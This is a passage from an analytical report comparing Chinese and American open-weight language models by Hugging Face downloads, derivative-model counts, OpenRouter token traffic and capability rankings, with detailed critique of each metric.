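Here *D(m, t)* is the number of downloads that model *m* has *t* days after its release, and *C₁₀(b, t)* is the benchmark for size class *b*. Lambert and Brand take up to 20 of the most downloaded models in the class, count each model's downloads *t* days after its release, and use the tenth-highest count as the benchmark. They chose the tenth-highest count rather than the average because one very popular model can raise the average about tenfold. They calculate scores at seven ages, from 7 to 365 days.

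Thirty days after its release, Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads. The benchmark at that age for models with 1 to 5 billion parameters was 500,000, so Qwen3.5-4B's score is 2.4 million divided by 500,000, or 4.8. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 2.7 million downloads at the same age, but its score is 13.1 because the benchmark for its size class was lower, at about 206,000.

| Model | Developer | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days |
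|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | 19.2 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | Nvidia (US) | 17.0 | 14.9 | too new |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai (China) | 5.9 | 20.2 | 7.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI (China) | 1.6 | 6.4 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Alibaba (China) | 4.2 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | MiniMax (China) | 4.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| GLM 4.7 | Z.ai (China) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

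After 180 days, gpt-oss-120b was still at 20.3 times its benchmark. Lambert and Brand compare the two American models with DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7, and infer that American models are relatively popular even long after release. The comparison is selective because GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 also did well. Still, the scores show that a strong new American model can gain many users quickly, which is not apparent from the national totals.

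Scores from different size classes are hard to compare. At 90 days gpt-oss-120b had 10.3 million downloads and Kimi K2.5 had 10.4 million, but the American model's score is more than twice as high because Kimi K2.5 belongs to the class above 250 billion parameters, whose benchmark at that age was more than double that of gpt-oss-120b's class. The metric also favours recent models, because it compares their downloads with those of older models in their early months, when people downloaded far fewer models of any kind.

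DeepSeek V3.2 had only 648,000 downloads after 90 days, but in the list from 23 May 2026 it has 16 million and ranks fourth in its class. Nearly all its downloads came after the first three months, so that period can be a poor basis for judging a model. Lambert and Brand do not comment on the jump, which could reflect either real interest or software that began to fetch the model automatically.

Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an online tracker, has scores for models from late summer 2026. A week after release, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 4.1 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash scored 4.9. Hy4 preview, a very large model from the Chinese company Tencent, scored only 0.06, although it had once been the most used model on OpenRouter. People can use a model of that size through an online service without downloading it.

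### How much of the lead is Qwen's

When China's cumulative downloads passed those of the United States in late July 2025, Qwen was still slightly behind Llama, so DeepSeek and the other Chinese developers must together have had more downloads than the other American developers.

By March 2026 the position had reversed. In Lambert and Brand's count, Qwen was 466 million downloads ahead of Llama, which was more than China's overall lead of 428 million over the United States. Excluding these two families, American developers led, with about 247 million downloads to Chinese developers' total of about 208 million.

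In the stricter count by Longpre and colleagues, which covers the year to August 2025, DeepSeek ranks first, with about twice Qwen's share of downloads. Qwen's share is lower in this count because it removes most repeat downloads and credits repackaged copies to their uploaders. Qwen does better in counts that include repeat downloads. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) used the Longpre study's public dashboard and found more than 750 million downloads in 2025 for small Qwen2.5 models alone.

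Even in the stricter count, China led by only 1.3 percentage points, and removing either DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen alone would have put it behind. Those two companies accounted for China's lead in downloads during 2025, and by early 2026 the lead was essentially Alibaba's. The exact proportions are unreliable, and Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". But Qwen had almost twice Llama's downloads by March 2026, and the gap was still widening, so ordinary errors in the data are unlikely to change which is ahead.

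New American models had not changed Qwen's position by the end of November 2026 either. According to 凤凰网's summary of Hugging Face's Fall report, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has 2.44 million downloads and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B has 1.25 million. At its September rate, the Qwen family gained that many in less than a day. Meta's history suggests that Qwen could still lose its position quickly. By The Stochastic Parrot's count, Meta once had 30% of language-model downloads but had only 4.6% by September 2026.

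## Records of derivative models

Counts of derivative models show which models developers choose to build on. Downloads are a weaker sign of choice because a test server can download the same model repeatedly and automatically, whereas the maker of a derivative has to choose a base model, gather training data and pay for computing time. China's lead looks larger in derivatives than in downloads. Meinhardt and colleagues put the Chinese share of new derivatives on Hugging Face at 63% in September 2025, compared with 17.1% of downloads in the year to August.

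### How analysts count derivatives

Someone who publishes an adapted model on Hugging Face can name its parent in a tag of the form "base_model:ORG/MODEL". If the Kenyan insurer published its claims program, the tag might read "base_model:Qwen/Qwen3-4B". The count relies on publishers' tags, so it misses derivatives that have no tag and may assign those with the wrong tag to the wrong country.

The 63% comes from the ATOM Project, whose current rules appear in the April 2026 report by Lambert and Brand. The project counts a derivative only if it has more than five lifetime downloads and its parent is on the project's list of about 1,500 language models. It excludes copies in formats such as GGUF and MLX, which people use to run a model on their own computers. Making these copies involves no further training, and they are especially common for small, popular models.

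Five downloads is a low threshold, and Lambert and Brand attribute the unusual figures for June 2024 mostly to spam that passed it. This weakens their claim that Qwen became the leading base model "as early as June 2024". Meta's Llama then led for the rest of the year. The release of Qwen 2.5 that September is a safer starting point for Qwen's rise.

### What the 63% measures

Meinhardt and colleagues write that "Chinese fine-tuned or derivative models" made up 63% of the new ones, but the caption of their chart shows that they classified models by the region of the base model. If a hospital in Ohio adapts Qwen and publishes the result, they count that model as Chinese.

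The 63% therefore shows how often developers chose a Chinese base model, but not where those developers were. It would be good evidence for the "global" lead in the headline if most of them worked outside China, but would mainly reflect Alibaba's strength at home if most worked in China.

Some derivatives of Chinese models are certainly American. According to 华尔街见闻, Hugging Face's Summer report found that most of the open models above 100 billion parameters released by US organisations in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations or conversions of Chinese models. But many of these were technical conversions. The chipmaker AMD, for example, uploaded many converted versions of very large models but no original model of that size.

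The total also doesn't cover "all" new derivatives. Lambert and Brand's list of developers includes no South Korean companies, so the total would exclude derivatives of LG's models.

### The change since 2023

CAISI's chart of derivatives, which Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce, shows uploads based on Chinese models outnumbering those based on American models from February 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues date the change to January, a month earlier than CAISI does in its text. By September, Alibaba's models had more derivatives than those of Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI combined.

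Lambert and Brand's figures cover a longer period:

| Base model from | Earlier share of new derivatives | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 10% (November 2023) | 70% |
| Europe | 58% (January 2024, its peak) | 4% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 1% (January 2024) | 69% |
| Meta (Llama) | 44% (August 2024, its peak) | 11% |

As with downloads, the Qwen3.5 release may have somewhat inflated China's share in February 2026. Lambert and Brand describe Qwen's share since May 2025 more cautiously, as "40% or more" and growing slowly. But China already had 63% in September 2025, so its majority didn't depend on that release.

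CAISI argued that derivatives matter commercially because the developers who make them often improve the original model and help entrench it. Fortune (2026) describes a similar cycle, in which derivatives attract new users who build more derivatives, and adds that Alibaba strengthens the cycle by offering Qwen through its cloud service. The cycle is plausible, but Meta's decline suggests that it can break quickly. Llama lost three quarters of its share in a year and a half despite its large community and thousands of derivatives.

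### Qwen's 69% and China's 70%

The 69% share for Qwen and the 70% share for China fit the other figures, even though they leave only one percentage point for DeepSeek and every other Chinese developer. If China had 70% and Europe 4%, the United States had 26%. Meta's 11% and the roughly 10% that Lambert and Brand give for Google make up about 21 points of that, leaving about five for Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft and the rest.

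Size probably explains why DeepSeek has so few derivatives. Few developers have the hardware to adapt a model as large as R1, but a student can adapt a small Qwen model on a single graphics processor. The most advanced Chinese models can therefore be widely used even if these records show few derivatives of them.

China's lead in derivatives thus depends even more on one company than its lead in downloads, where Alibaba had 82% of the Chinese total. Without Qwen and its derivatives, China's share in February 2026 would have been about 3%.

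### From 113,000 derivatives to 300,000

Published counts of Qwen derivatives vary widely. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 counting every model with a Qwen tag. Its Summer report, which Constellation Research quotes, gave 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. CCPIT repeats that number for Hugging Face but also gives a total of more than 300,000, apparently for all platforms. The 151,448 count is the most useful for comparison because Hugging Face published figures for Google and Meta alongside it.

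Google had 82,506 derivatives. Qwen had 2.6 times as many as Meta, which puts Meta at about 58,000. Google and Meta together therefore had about 141,000, slightly fewer than Qwen. Qwen's lead was much wider in Lambert and Brand's monthly shares, where it had more than three times the combined share of the two companies.

Part of the difference arises because a lifetime total includes the years when Qwen was little known. The rest probably comes from the kinds of model counted. Only about 32,000 of Meta's derivatives were based on Llama, and Google's total probably includes many versions of older models such as BERT, which are not on Lambert and Brand's list. Qwen's lead is very large among recent language models but modest across all models ever adapted on the platform.

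### A Chinese model on an American base

One of the models that DeepSeek released alongside R1 is hard to assign to a country. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made it by training Meta's Llama on text generated by R1.

Lambert and Brand assign downloads to the organisation that released the model, and derivatives to the developer of the parent model. Downloads of this Llama-based DeepSeek model therefore count for China, but the model itself counts as a derivative for the United States if DeepSeek named Llama in the tag.

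If a student in Nairobi fine-tunes DeepSeek's version further and names it as the parent, her model counts for China as a DeepSeek derivative, although its weights descend from Meta's. The recursive attribution used by Longpre and colleagues, which traces each model back to its original ancestor, would credit both her model and DeepSeek's to the United States.

| Model | Downloads, by publisher | Derivatives, by named parent | Derivatives, by original base |
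|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's version of Llama | China | United States | United States |
| The student's version of DeepSeek's model | Not on the list | China | United States |

Both rules are reasonable, since the named parent shows whose model the student chose and the original base shows who paid for most of the training. The choice makes little difference to the national shares. If all Chinese developers other than Alibaba together had about 1% of new derivatives in February 2026, cases like the student's added at most that much to China's share.

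Unsloth is a bigger problem for Lambert and Brand's count. This community account publishes compressed and ready-to-train copies of other developers' models, including many of Qwen, and Hugging Face's Summer report ranks it as the third-largest source of derivatives. A developer who starts from one of these copies may name Unsloth as the parent. Because Unsloth is not on Lambert and Brand's list of developers, their count omits such derivatives and may understate the number of models that descend from Qwen.

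No version of the count includes distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. The tag records only where a model's weights came from. If an American company trained Llama on text from Qwen, the result would count as entirely American.

### Private and unused derivatives

All these figures leave out private models such as the Kenyan insurer's, so they overrepresent hobbyists, researchers and companies that want publicity. It is unclear whether private developers are more or less likely than these groups to choose Chinese models. A bank might avoid Qwen for security reasons, or it might use Qwen and prefer not to say so.

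The counts also give every derivative the same weight. A Qwen-based version of Singapore's national language model counts once, as does an abandoned experiment with six downloads. Since most models on Hugging Face have very few downloads, a large share of derivatives probably have hardly any users. The counts record what developers tried, which is weaker evidence than a record of what they went on to use.

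### South Korean developers

A South Korean study provides the best evidence of which models developers in one country outside China build on. Choi Seong-jin, a business professor at Hanyang University, wrote it for the private think tank Rockbridge Network Korea, which released it on 16 October 2026. *국내 AI 파생 모델 절반이 중국산…알리바바 '큐원'에 편중* (이, 2026), an article on the technology site ZDNet Korea, gives the fullest account of his method. Choi examined 7,939 derivatives of text-generating models from 1,993 Korean accounts on Hugging Face. The accounts published 1,845 of these derivatives between January and August 2026.

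Of those 1,845, 49.3% had a Chinese base model, 35.9% an American one and 14.9% a Korean one. The Chinese share had been 1.2% in 2023, 7.2% in 2024 and 22% in 2025. The American share fell from 79.5% in 2023. Qwen was the base for 864 models, about 95% of those built on Chinese models, and DeepSeek's models were the base for 19. The Korean figures independently support Lambert and Brand's finding that nearly all derivatives of Chinese models are built on Qwen.

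Lambert and Brand do not track Korean base models, so these must be removed from the total to compare the two studies. China's share in South Korea then rises to about 58%, compared with 70% worldwide in February 2026. The periods and filters differ, so the gap is only approximate. The worldwide share may be higher partly because it includes developers in China, who would be expected to use Qwen more than Koreans do. But 58% is still a majority, even though South Korea is a close ally of the United States and has its own language models.

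Press reports broadened Choi's finding. *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (Lee, 2026), in the Korea Times, refers to services in its headline, but Choi counted published models, many of which may never become part of a product. *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models* (Moon, 2026), in the Korea Herald, begins by referring to nearly half of all AI models that Korean developers released, but Choi counted only derivatives, which leaves out any model that a Korean company trained from scratch.

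According to Lee, the study attributes the appeal of Chinese models partly to price: their output costs about one thirty-fourth as much as output from comparable top models, or about a quarter as much over a full set of tests. Price may explain why developers prefer Qwen to a closed American model, but not why they prefer it to Google's Gemma, which is also free to download and had 14.7% of the derivatives. The study's other reasons fit that choice better: Qwen comes in many sizes, supports 119 languages and has a large collection of existing tools.

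Choi also looked for Chinese AI outside Hugging Face and found much less. No Chinese service was among South Korea's ten most used chatbot apps in July 2026, and the public code of 36 major companies contained no mention of Chinese models. None of the 102 small and medium-sized companies in a survey reported using Chinese AI services, according to 李 and 唐's (2026) article *韩智库报告：今年1至8月，韩国近半新AI模型基于中国基模* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. But 14 of 57 individual developers had GitHub code involving Chinese models.

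Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese robotics researcher whom 李 and 唐 interviewed, argues that the platform data and the survey are consistent because the former reflect what developers choose for technical reasons, while the latter reflects what companies formally buy and approve. He is probably right, but the survey may also miss some commercial use. Moon quotes an official who said "We mainly use Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek" for services with many users. Companies may also have been reluctant to admit using Chinese models, since data leaks were the most common reason they gave for avoiding them.

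The study warns that developers who depend on one supplier could suffer if that supplier changed its licence. In December 2026 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 중국 AI에 내준 안방…한국 이용 제한 현실로*, reported that the licences of some models from Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax exclude South Korea. These restrictions affect few existing derivatives, because fewer than 30 of the 1,845 were built on a Chinese model from a developer other than Alibaba or DeepSeek. A similar restriction on future Qwen models would have a much larger effect.

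## Traffic on model-serving platforms

Downloads and derivatives show that someone obtained or adapted a model. OpenRouter's records come closer to showing actual use, because they measure how much text each model handles. Developers who don't want to run a model themselves can send requests to OpenRouter, choosing from several hundred models each time. OpenRouter forwards each request to a company that runs the chosen model, returns the answer and charges the developer. Its catalogue includes both open-weight models and closed ones such as Anthropic's Claude.

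### What OpenRouter counts

OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published a study of this traffic, *State of AI*, in December 2025 (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025). It reports that OpenRouter served millions of developers and other users, and that more than half of the usage came from outside the United States. About 83% of the tokens were in English and 5% in simplified Chinese. These figures suggest that most of OpenRouter's users were outside China, at least in 2025, whereas download shares don't show where a model's users are.

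The token count covers the text users send and the text the model produces, including its reasoning. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) warns that the total does not measure users, requests or money. By late 2025 the average request had more than 6,000 tokens of input and about 400 of output, and programming requests often had over 20,000 tokens of input.

Suppose the Kenyan insurer used OpenRouter instead of its own servers. A letter of 500 tokens and a reply of 300 would add 800 tokens to the count. A programming agent, which works through a task in many steps, might send 50 requests of 20,000 tokens to fix one bug, much of it the same code each time. That adds a million tokens, as many as 1,250 letters and their replies. A model that is popular for programming can therefore lead the ranking with fairly few users.

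### The Chinese share of open-model traffic

Among the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter each month, Chinese models' share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. OpenRouter gave them data only for those ten models, so the figures exclude all closed models and lower-ranked open models.

Aubakirova and colleagues included closed models and found much lower shares for Chinese open models, from as little as 1.2% of all tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. The two results are compatible, because open models together had only about a third of the traffic by late 2025, and 72.7% of a third is about 24%.

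Over the year to November 2025, Chinese open models averaged 13.0% of weekly tokens, slightly less than other open models (13.7%) and far less than closed models from outside China (70%). But in the study's totals for the ten largest open-model developers, the five Chinese developers had 23.3 trillion tokens and the other five had 10.5 trillion. The weekly average probably explains part of the difference, since it gives a low-traffic week in 2024 the same weight as a high-traffic week in late 2025, when Chinese models were doing much better.

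The shares of individual developers changed very quickly in Lambert and Brand's data:

| Developer | Earlier share of top-ten tokens | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 37.4% (January 2025, its peak) | 0% (August 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 75.6% (June 2025) | 31.1% (January 2026) |
| Xiaomi | 0% (before December 2025) | 27.2% (January 2026) |

A zero means that none of the developer's models made the top ten. Some people surely went on using Llama, which was gaining about 25 million downloads a month on Hugging Face long after it had dropped off this list. Xiaomi, better known for phones, accounted for more than a quarter of the tokens within about a month of releasing a single model, MiMo-V2-Flash. Developers on OpenRouter can switch models easily, so its figures reflect changes in preference much sooner than cumulative downloads do. Promotions can also affect the figures. Aubakirova and colleagues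 link a late surge in new kinds of traffic for xAI's models to a period when some apps offered one of those models free.

DeepSeek and Xiaomi together accounted for 58 of the 73 percentage points in China's traffic share in January 2026. China's lead was as concentrated in traffic as in downloads, but in different companies.

Aubakirova and colleagues estimate that roleplay, such as interactive stories and conversations with invented characters, made up about half of all tokens on open models from May 2025. On Chinese open models, roleplay made up about a third of tokens, and programming and technology together made up 39%. Among the two largest Chinese model families, roleplay and casual chat often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's tokens, while programming made up 40% to 60% of Qwen's.

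### Rankings that include closed models

American closed models still dominated OpenRouter overall when the Stanford brief appeared. In the week of 1 December 2025, the nine most-used models all came from xAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. By the end of November 2026, Chinese models had been ahead of American ones for 31 weeks in a row, since late April.

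Chinese media publish these tallies every week. In early August, Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026) reported 34.25 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 9.17 trillion for American ones. By mid-November the Chinese figure had reached 119.1 trillion, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). 刘 (2026) gives the platform's total for that week in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026) cover two of the weeks in between.

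| Week in 2026 | All models (trillion tokens) | Chinese models on the list | American models on the list | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–9 August | not given | 34.25 | 9.17 | Global Times |
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | Yicai Global |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.74 | 18.97 | Chu |
| 9–15 November | 194 | 119.1 | about 14.8 | People's Daily, 刘 |
| 23–29 November | 252 | 165.94 | 18.27 | 刘 |

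The country totals fall well short of the total for all models because they cover only the nine or ten most-used ones. In the September week, American models would have been slightly ahead if they had received every token that went to unlisted models, which is very unlikely. From October, an American lead was impossible because the listed Chinese models had more than half of all tokens in each of the last three weeks of the table.

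Weekly changes are unreliable, however, because the list is short. American use seemed to jump by almost 30% in the week after 15 November, from 14.8 to 19.2 trillion tokens. Most of the increase came from a third American model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which appears among the top nine in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026). The two American models already on the list, from OpenAI and Anthropic, gained less than a trillion tokens between them. The list also includes models whose country of origin is unknown. China Daily's *Chinese models lead in weekly global AI usage* (2026) reported that Space Bunny Alpha, from an anonymous developer, handled nearly 14 trillion tokens in less than a week in September, about as many as all the listed American models. Some testers suspected that the Chinese company MiniMax had made it.

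The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller when measured in requests instead of tokens. In the week of 2 to 8 November, the Chinese models listed in 东方财富网's *210万亿Token！全球AI大模型周调用量榜单出炉 中国产品拿下前五中四席* (2026) accounted for 116.18 trillion tokens and the American ones for 13.98 trillion, a ratio of more than eight to one. In OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* for the same week, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent together had 47% of text requests, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had 39%.

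The two measures differ partly because the request shares include all of a developer's models, while the token totals cover only the ten models with the most tokens. Google had 13.6% of requests, but none of its models was in the top ten by tokens in mid-November, so the American token total left out its traffic. Requests to the leading Chinese models may also be longer on average. China was ahead by both measures, but the request shares are a better measure of the size of its lead because they include developers whose use is spread over many models.

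One DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash 1017, handled 100 trillion of the 252 trillion tokens in the last week of November. The other listed Chinese models handled 66 trillion, more than three times the American figure.

The weekly tallies sort models by country, not by whether their weights are public. They probably mostly reflect open-weight models, since Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, puts Chinese open models alone at more than half of OpenRouter's use by mid-2026. American models lost share even though their traffic grew. OpenRouter handled 6.18 trillion tokens in total in the first week of December 2025, about a third of what the listed American models alone handled a year later.

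### How representative OpenRouter is

Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a source because of its limited users and choice of models, and because its figures are "skewed towards models that do not have APIs available elsewhere". An API is the interface through which a program sends requests to a model. A company that wants OpenAI's models can buy access directly from OpenAI, and that traffic never reaches OpenRouter. The makers of many open models don't sell access, so people who don't want to run those models themselves have to find another company that sells it, and OpenRouter is an easy place to look.

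This objection is strongest against the late 2026 rankings, which compare mostly open Chinese models with mostly closed American ones. It matters less for Lambert and Brand's 72.7% figure, which covers only open models. It also applies less well to some Chinese developers, since DeepSeek sells access to its own models, though foreign customers may prefer to use them through a host outside China.

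Lambert and Brand say that all available usage data correlates strongly with Hugging Face downloads and shows the same trend, though they do not answer Longpre and colleagues directly. This is true of countries, since China moved ahead on both Hugging Face and OpenRouter, but much less so of companies. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for most downloads of Chinese models and nearly all their derivatives, yet it had only 5.7% of OpenRouter's requests in early November 2026 and no model in the top ten by tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that people often run small models on their own machines, where OpenRouter cannot count them. China leads on both platforms partly because Alibaba is strong on Hugging Face and DeepSeek is strong on OpenRouter.

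Data from another platform strengthen Longpre and colleagues' objection. Asplund estimates that Chinese open models alone accounted for more than half of OpenRouter's use by mid-2026. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that in June 2026, open-weight models from all countries together accounted for only 29% of the tokens on Vercel, a rival service for developers. OpenRouter's shares therefore should not be read as shares of the world market. The same applies to a People's Daily figure, repeated by Global Times, that Chinese models account for over 30% of the tokens US companies use each week. The article doesn't name the platform behind the figure, which can only describe that platform's American customers.

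OpenRouter is also small. It processed 119.1 trillion tokens through Chinese models in one week, or about 17 trillion a day. That equals about 3.4% of daily token use in China, which People's Daily puts at more than 500 trillion. The two figures cover different things, because OpenRouter's traffic comes from around the world and the 500 trillion includes models of any origin used in China. But if people in China mostly use Chinese models, as seems likely, the great majority of those models' use is in China and doesn't appear in OpenRouter's rankings.

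### Closed models' share of use and revenue

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for running language models. Nagle and Yue followed its daily traffic from May to September 2025. MIT Sloan reports that closed models had nearly 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue, even though Nagle thinks OpenRouter attracts people who are unusually willing to use open models. If he is right, closed models had an even larger share of the paid market elsewhere. The estimate does not cover open models that companies run on their own servers.

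Closed models earned 96% of the revenue on 80% of the tokens, while open models earned 4% on 20%. Open models therefore earned one sixth as much per token, which matches the average price difference that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) cites from the study.

| Period | Where | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of revenue or spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–September 2025 | OpenRouter | about 20% | about 4% |
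| June 2026 | Vercel | 29% | under 4% |

On Vercel, Anthropic alone had 32% of the tokens and 61% of the spending, so customers paid at least 13 times as much for a token from Anthropic as for one from an open model. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* quotes a 2026 Mozilla report that puts open models at 20% of tokens and 4% of revenue. Nagle and Yue gave the same numbers, so Mozilla may be repeating their estimate, and its report can't safely be treated as new evidence for 2026.

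Users still spent more on American models after Chinese models took most of OpenRouter's tokens. In 刘's November figures, software tasks made up 40.2% of spending on the platform, and writing code, the largest single task, made up 16.2%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of the spending on writing code, ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 10.1%. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017 received 5.2%, although it handled almost a third of all tokens on the platform that week.

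In *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*, Roger Sheng, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, attributes China's lead in tokens to low prices. The 2025 data offered little support for this explanation. Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But they were comparing models of very different quality, and many of the cheapest were not good enough for most work, so their result can't show what happens when a capable model becomes cheap. The 2026 data fits the price explanation better. Asplund estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% as Chinese open models rose to more than half of the platform's use.

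## Performance rankings and benchmarks

The evidence on model quality comes mainly from rankings such as Arena, which are based on people's votes, and from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers. China's best open-weight models lead the best American open-weight models on both, but they trail the best closed American models.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

Arena converts millions of votes between pairs of anonymous answers into a score for each model. It uses Elo, a rating system that chess players also use. If model A has the score *R(A)* and model B has the score *R(B)*, the expected share of votes for A is:

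*E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))*

The expected split of votes between two models depends only on the difference between their scores. Models with equal scores should each get half the votes, and a model with a 400-point lead should get 91%.

In the ranking that Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce, the best Chinese open model, Z.ai's GLM-4.6, has 1442 points, 74 more than the best American one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has 1368. Under the Elo formula, GLM-4.6 should therefore win 1 / (1 + 10^(−74/400)), or about 60%, of the votes between the two.

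### The ranking of 4 December 2025

The ranking covers the 25 highest-scoring open-weight models on 4 December 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is 24th, behind 22 models from five Chinese companies. Alibaba has eight of these, DeepSeek seven, Z.ai and Moonshot AI three each, and the food-delivery company Meituan one. France's Mistral has the only other non-Chinese model in the top 25.

| Best open model from each developer | Arena score | Expected votes against gpt-oss-120b | Artificial Analysis index |
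|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 (Z.ai, China) | 1442 | 60% | 56 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI, China) | 1438 | 60% | 66 |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral, France) | 1429 | 59% | 40 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Instruct (Alibaba, China) | 1427 | 58% | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (DeepSeek, China) | 1426 | 58% | 57 |
| LongCat-Flash-Chat (Meituan, China) | 1420 | 57% | 49 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, US) | 1368 | – | 59 |

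The figure of 22 counts some models more than once. DeepSeek's V3.1 and V3.2-Exp each appear twice, with and without reasoning, and Moonshot AI's three entries are all versions of Kimi K2. But the lead doesn't depend on these repeats, because all five companies have at least one model ahead of the American gpt-oss-120b. Size doesn't explain the lead either, since Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has about a quarter as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b and scores higher, at 1382.

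The Artificial Analysis index, in the last column, ranks the models very differently. Only three of the 25 models score higher than gpt-oss-120b: Kimi K2 Thinking and two versions of Qwen3. Mistral Large 3 drops from fourth place to last. Arena's voters choose the answer they like better, whereas the index measures how well models solve difficult problems, which favours models that reason before they answer. China led on both measures, but Meinhardt and colleagues mention only the Arena result for gpt-oss-120b in their text, which makes the American position look worse than it does in their table.

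Closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI scored slightly higher on Arena that day than the best Chinese models, but Arena listed them as tied for first place because the differences were too small to be reliable. Meinhardt and colleagues cite this tie as evidence that the best Chinese open models "barely trail" closed American ones. But two of the four Chinese companies in the tie, Baidu and Alibaba, probably earned their places with closed models, since Baidu has no model in the open-weight table and Alibaba's best open model ranks second.

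The ranking is also little help in judging the small models that most people download. The smallest entry whose name gives its size has 30 billion parameters, far more than those models have, and the Kenyan insurer's small Qwen model is not on the list.

### Five developers or a dozen

The Decoder opened its article by claiming that "at least a dozen Chinese institutions now produce state-of-the-art AI models". Meinhardt and colleagues had written only that more than a dozen release "powerful" ones. Of the 13 organisations they name, only Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI have a model in the table. The fifth company in the table, Meituan, isn't among the 13. Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance and MiniMax are among the 13 but have no model in the top 25.

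A company may be missing from the table because Arena didn't test its models or because it kept its best model closed, as Baidu probably did, so its absence doesn't prove that its models were weak. Still, the table supports a claim about five Chinese developers, not twelve. Five is a clear lead in the number of developers near the top, since the United States and France have one each.

### Composite indices and the seven-month lag

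A single test can favour one model by chance or by design, so researchers often combine many. Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average of about ten tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index combined 39 benchmarks when Meinhardt and colleagues used it. Not every model has results for every test, so Epoch AI fits a statistical model to the available results and estimates one general score for each AI model. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, scores 150.

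The seven-month average lag that The Decoder cited comes from this index. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score so far and finds the last date on which the best American score was no more than one point higher. On 1 December 2025, for example, the best Chinese score was about 145.3. The best American score was no more than a point above that until 16 April, when OpenAI released o3, which scored 146.8, so the lag on 1 December was about seven and a half months.

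The daily lag ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, 14 months after OpenAI released it. As of about January 2026, no Chinese model had passed o3.

Among open-weight models, the order is reversed, with China ahead of the United States. Lambert and Brand tracked the best open model from each region on Arena and found that China took the lead in December 2024 with DeepSeek's V3. The Artificial Analysis index also put China ahead from late 2024. By Epoch AI's scores, American developers did not match DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, until gpt-oss-120b came out that August. R1 scored 139.3 and gpt-oss-120b scored 139.6.

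Because the best American models are closed, China can be ahead among open models and behind overall, as scores from Epoch AI's index show:

| | About January 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed American model | 154.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 159.4 (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| Best Chinese open-weight model | 145.3 (Qwen3-235B-Thinking) | 151.6 (Kimi K2.6) |
| gpt-oss-120b (American, open-weight) | 139.6 | 140.8 |

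In January, the overall American lead was more certain than the Chinese lead among open models. Epoch AI's margin of error for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, 141.9 to 148.4, overlapped with the margin for gpt-oss-120b but not with Gemini 3 Pro's. By May, Kimi K2.6 was almost 11 points ahead of gpt-oss-120b, about twice the January difference, and the margins no longer overlapped. The gap to the best closed model had hardly changed. The May comparison may slightly overstate China's lead, because Epoch AI had no score for Google's newer open model, Gemma 4.

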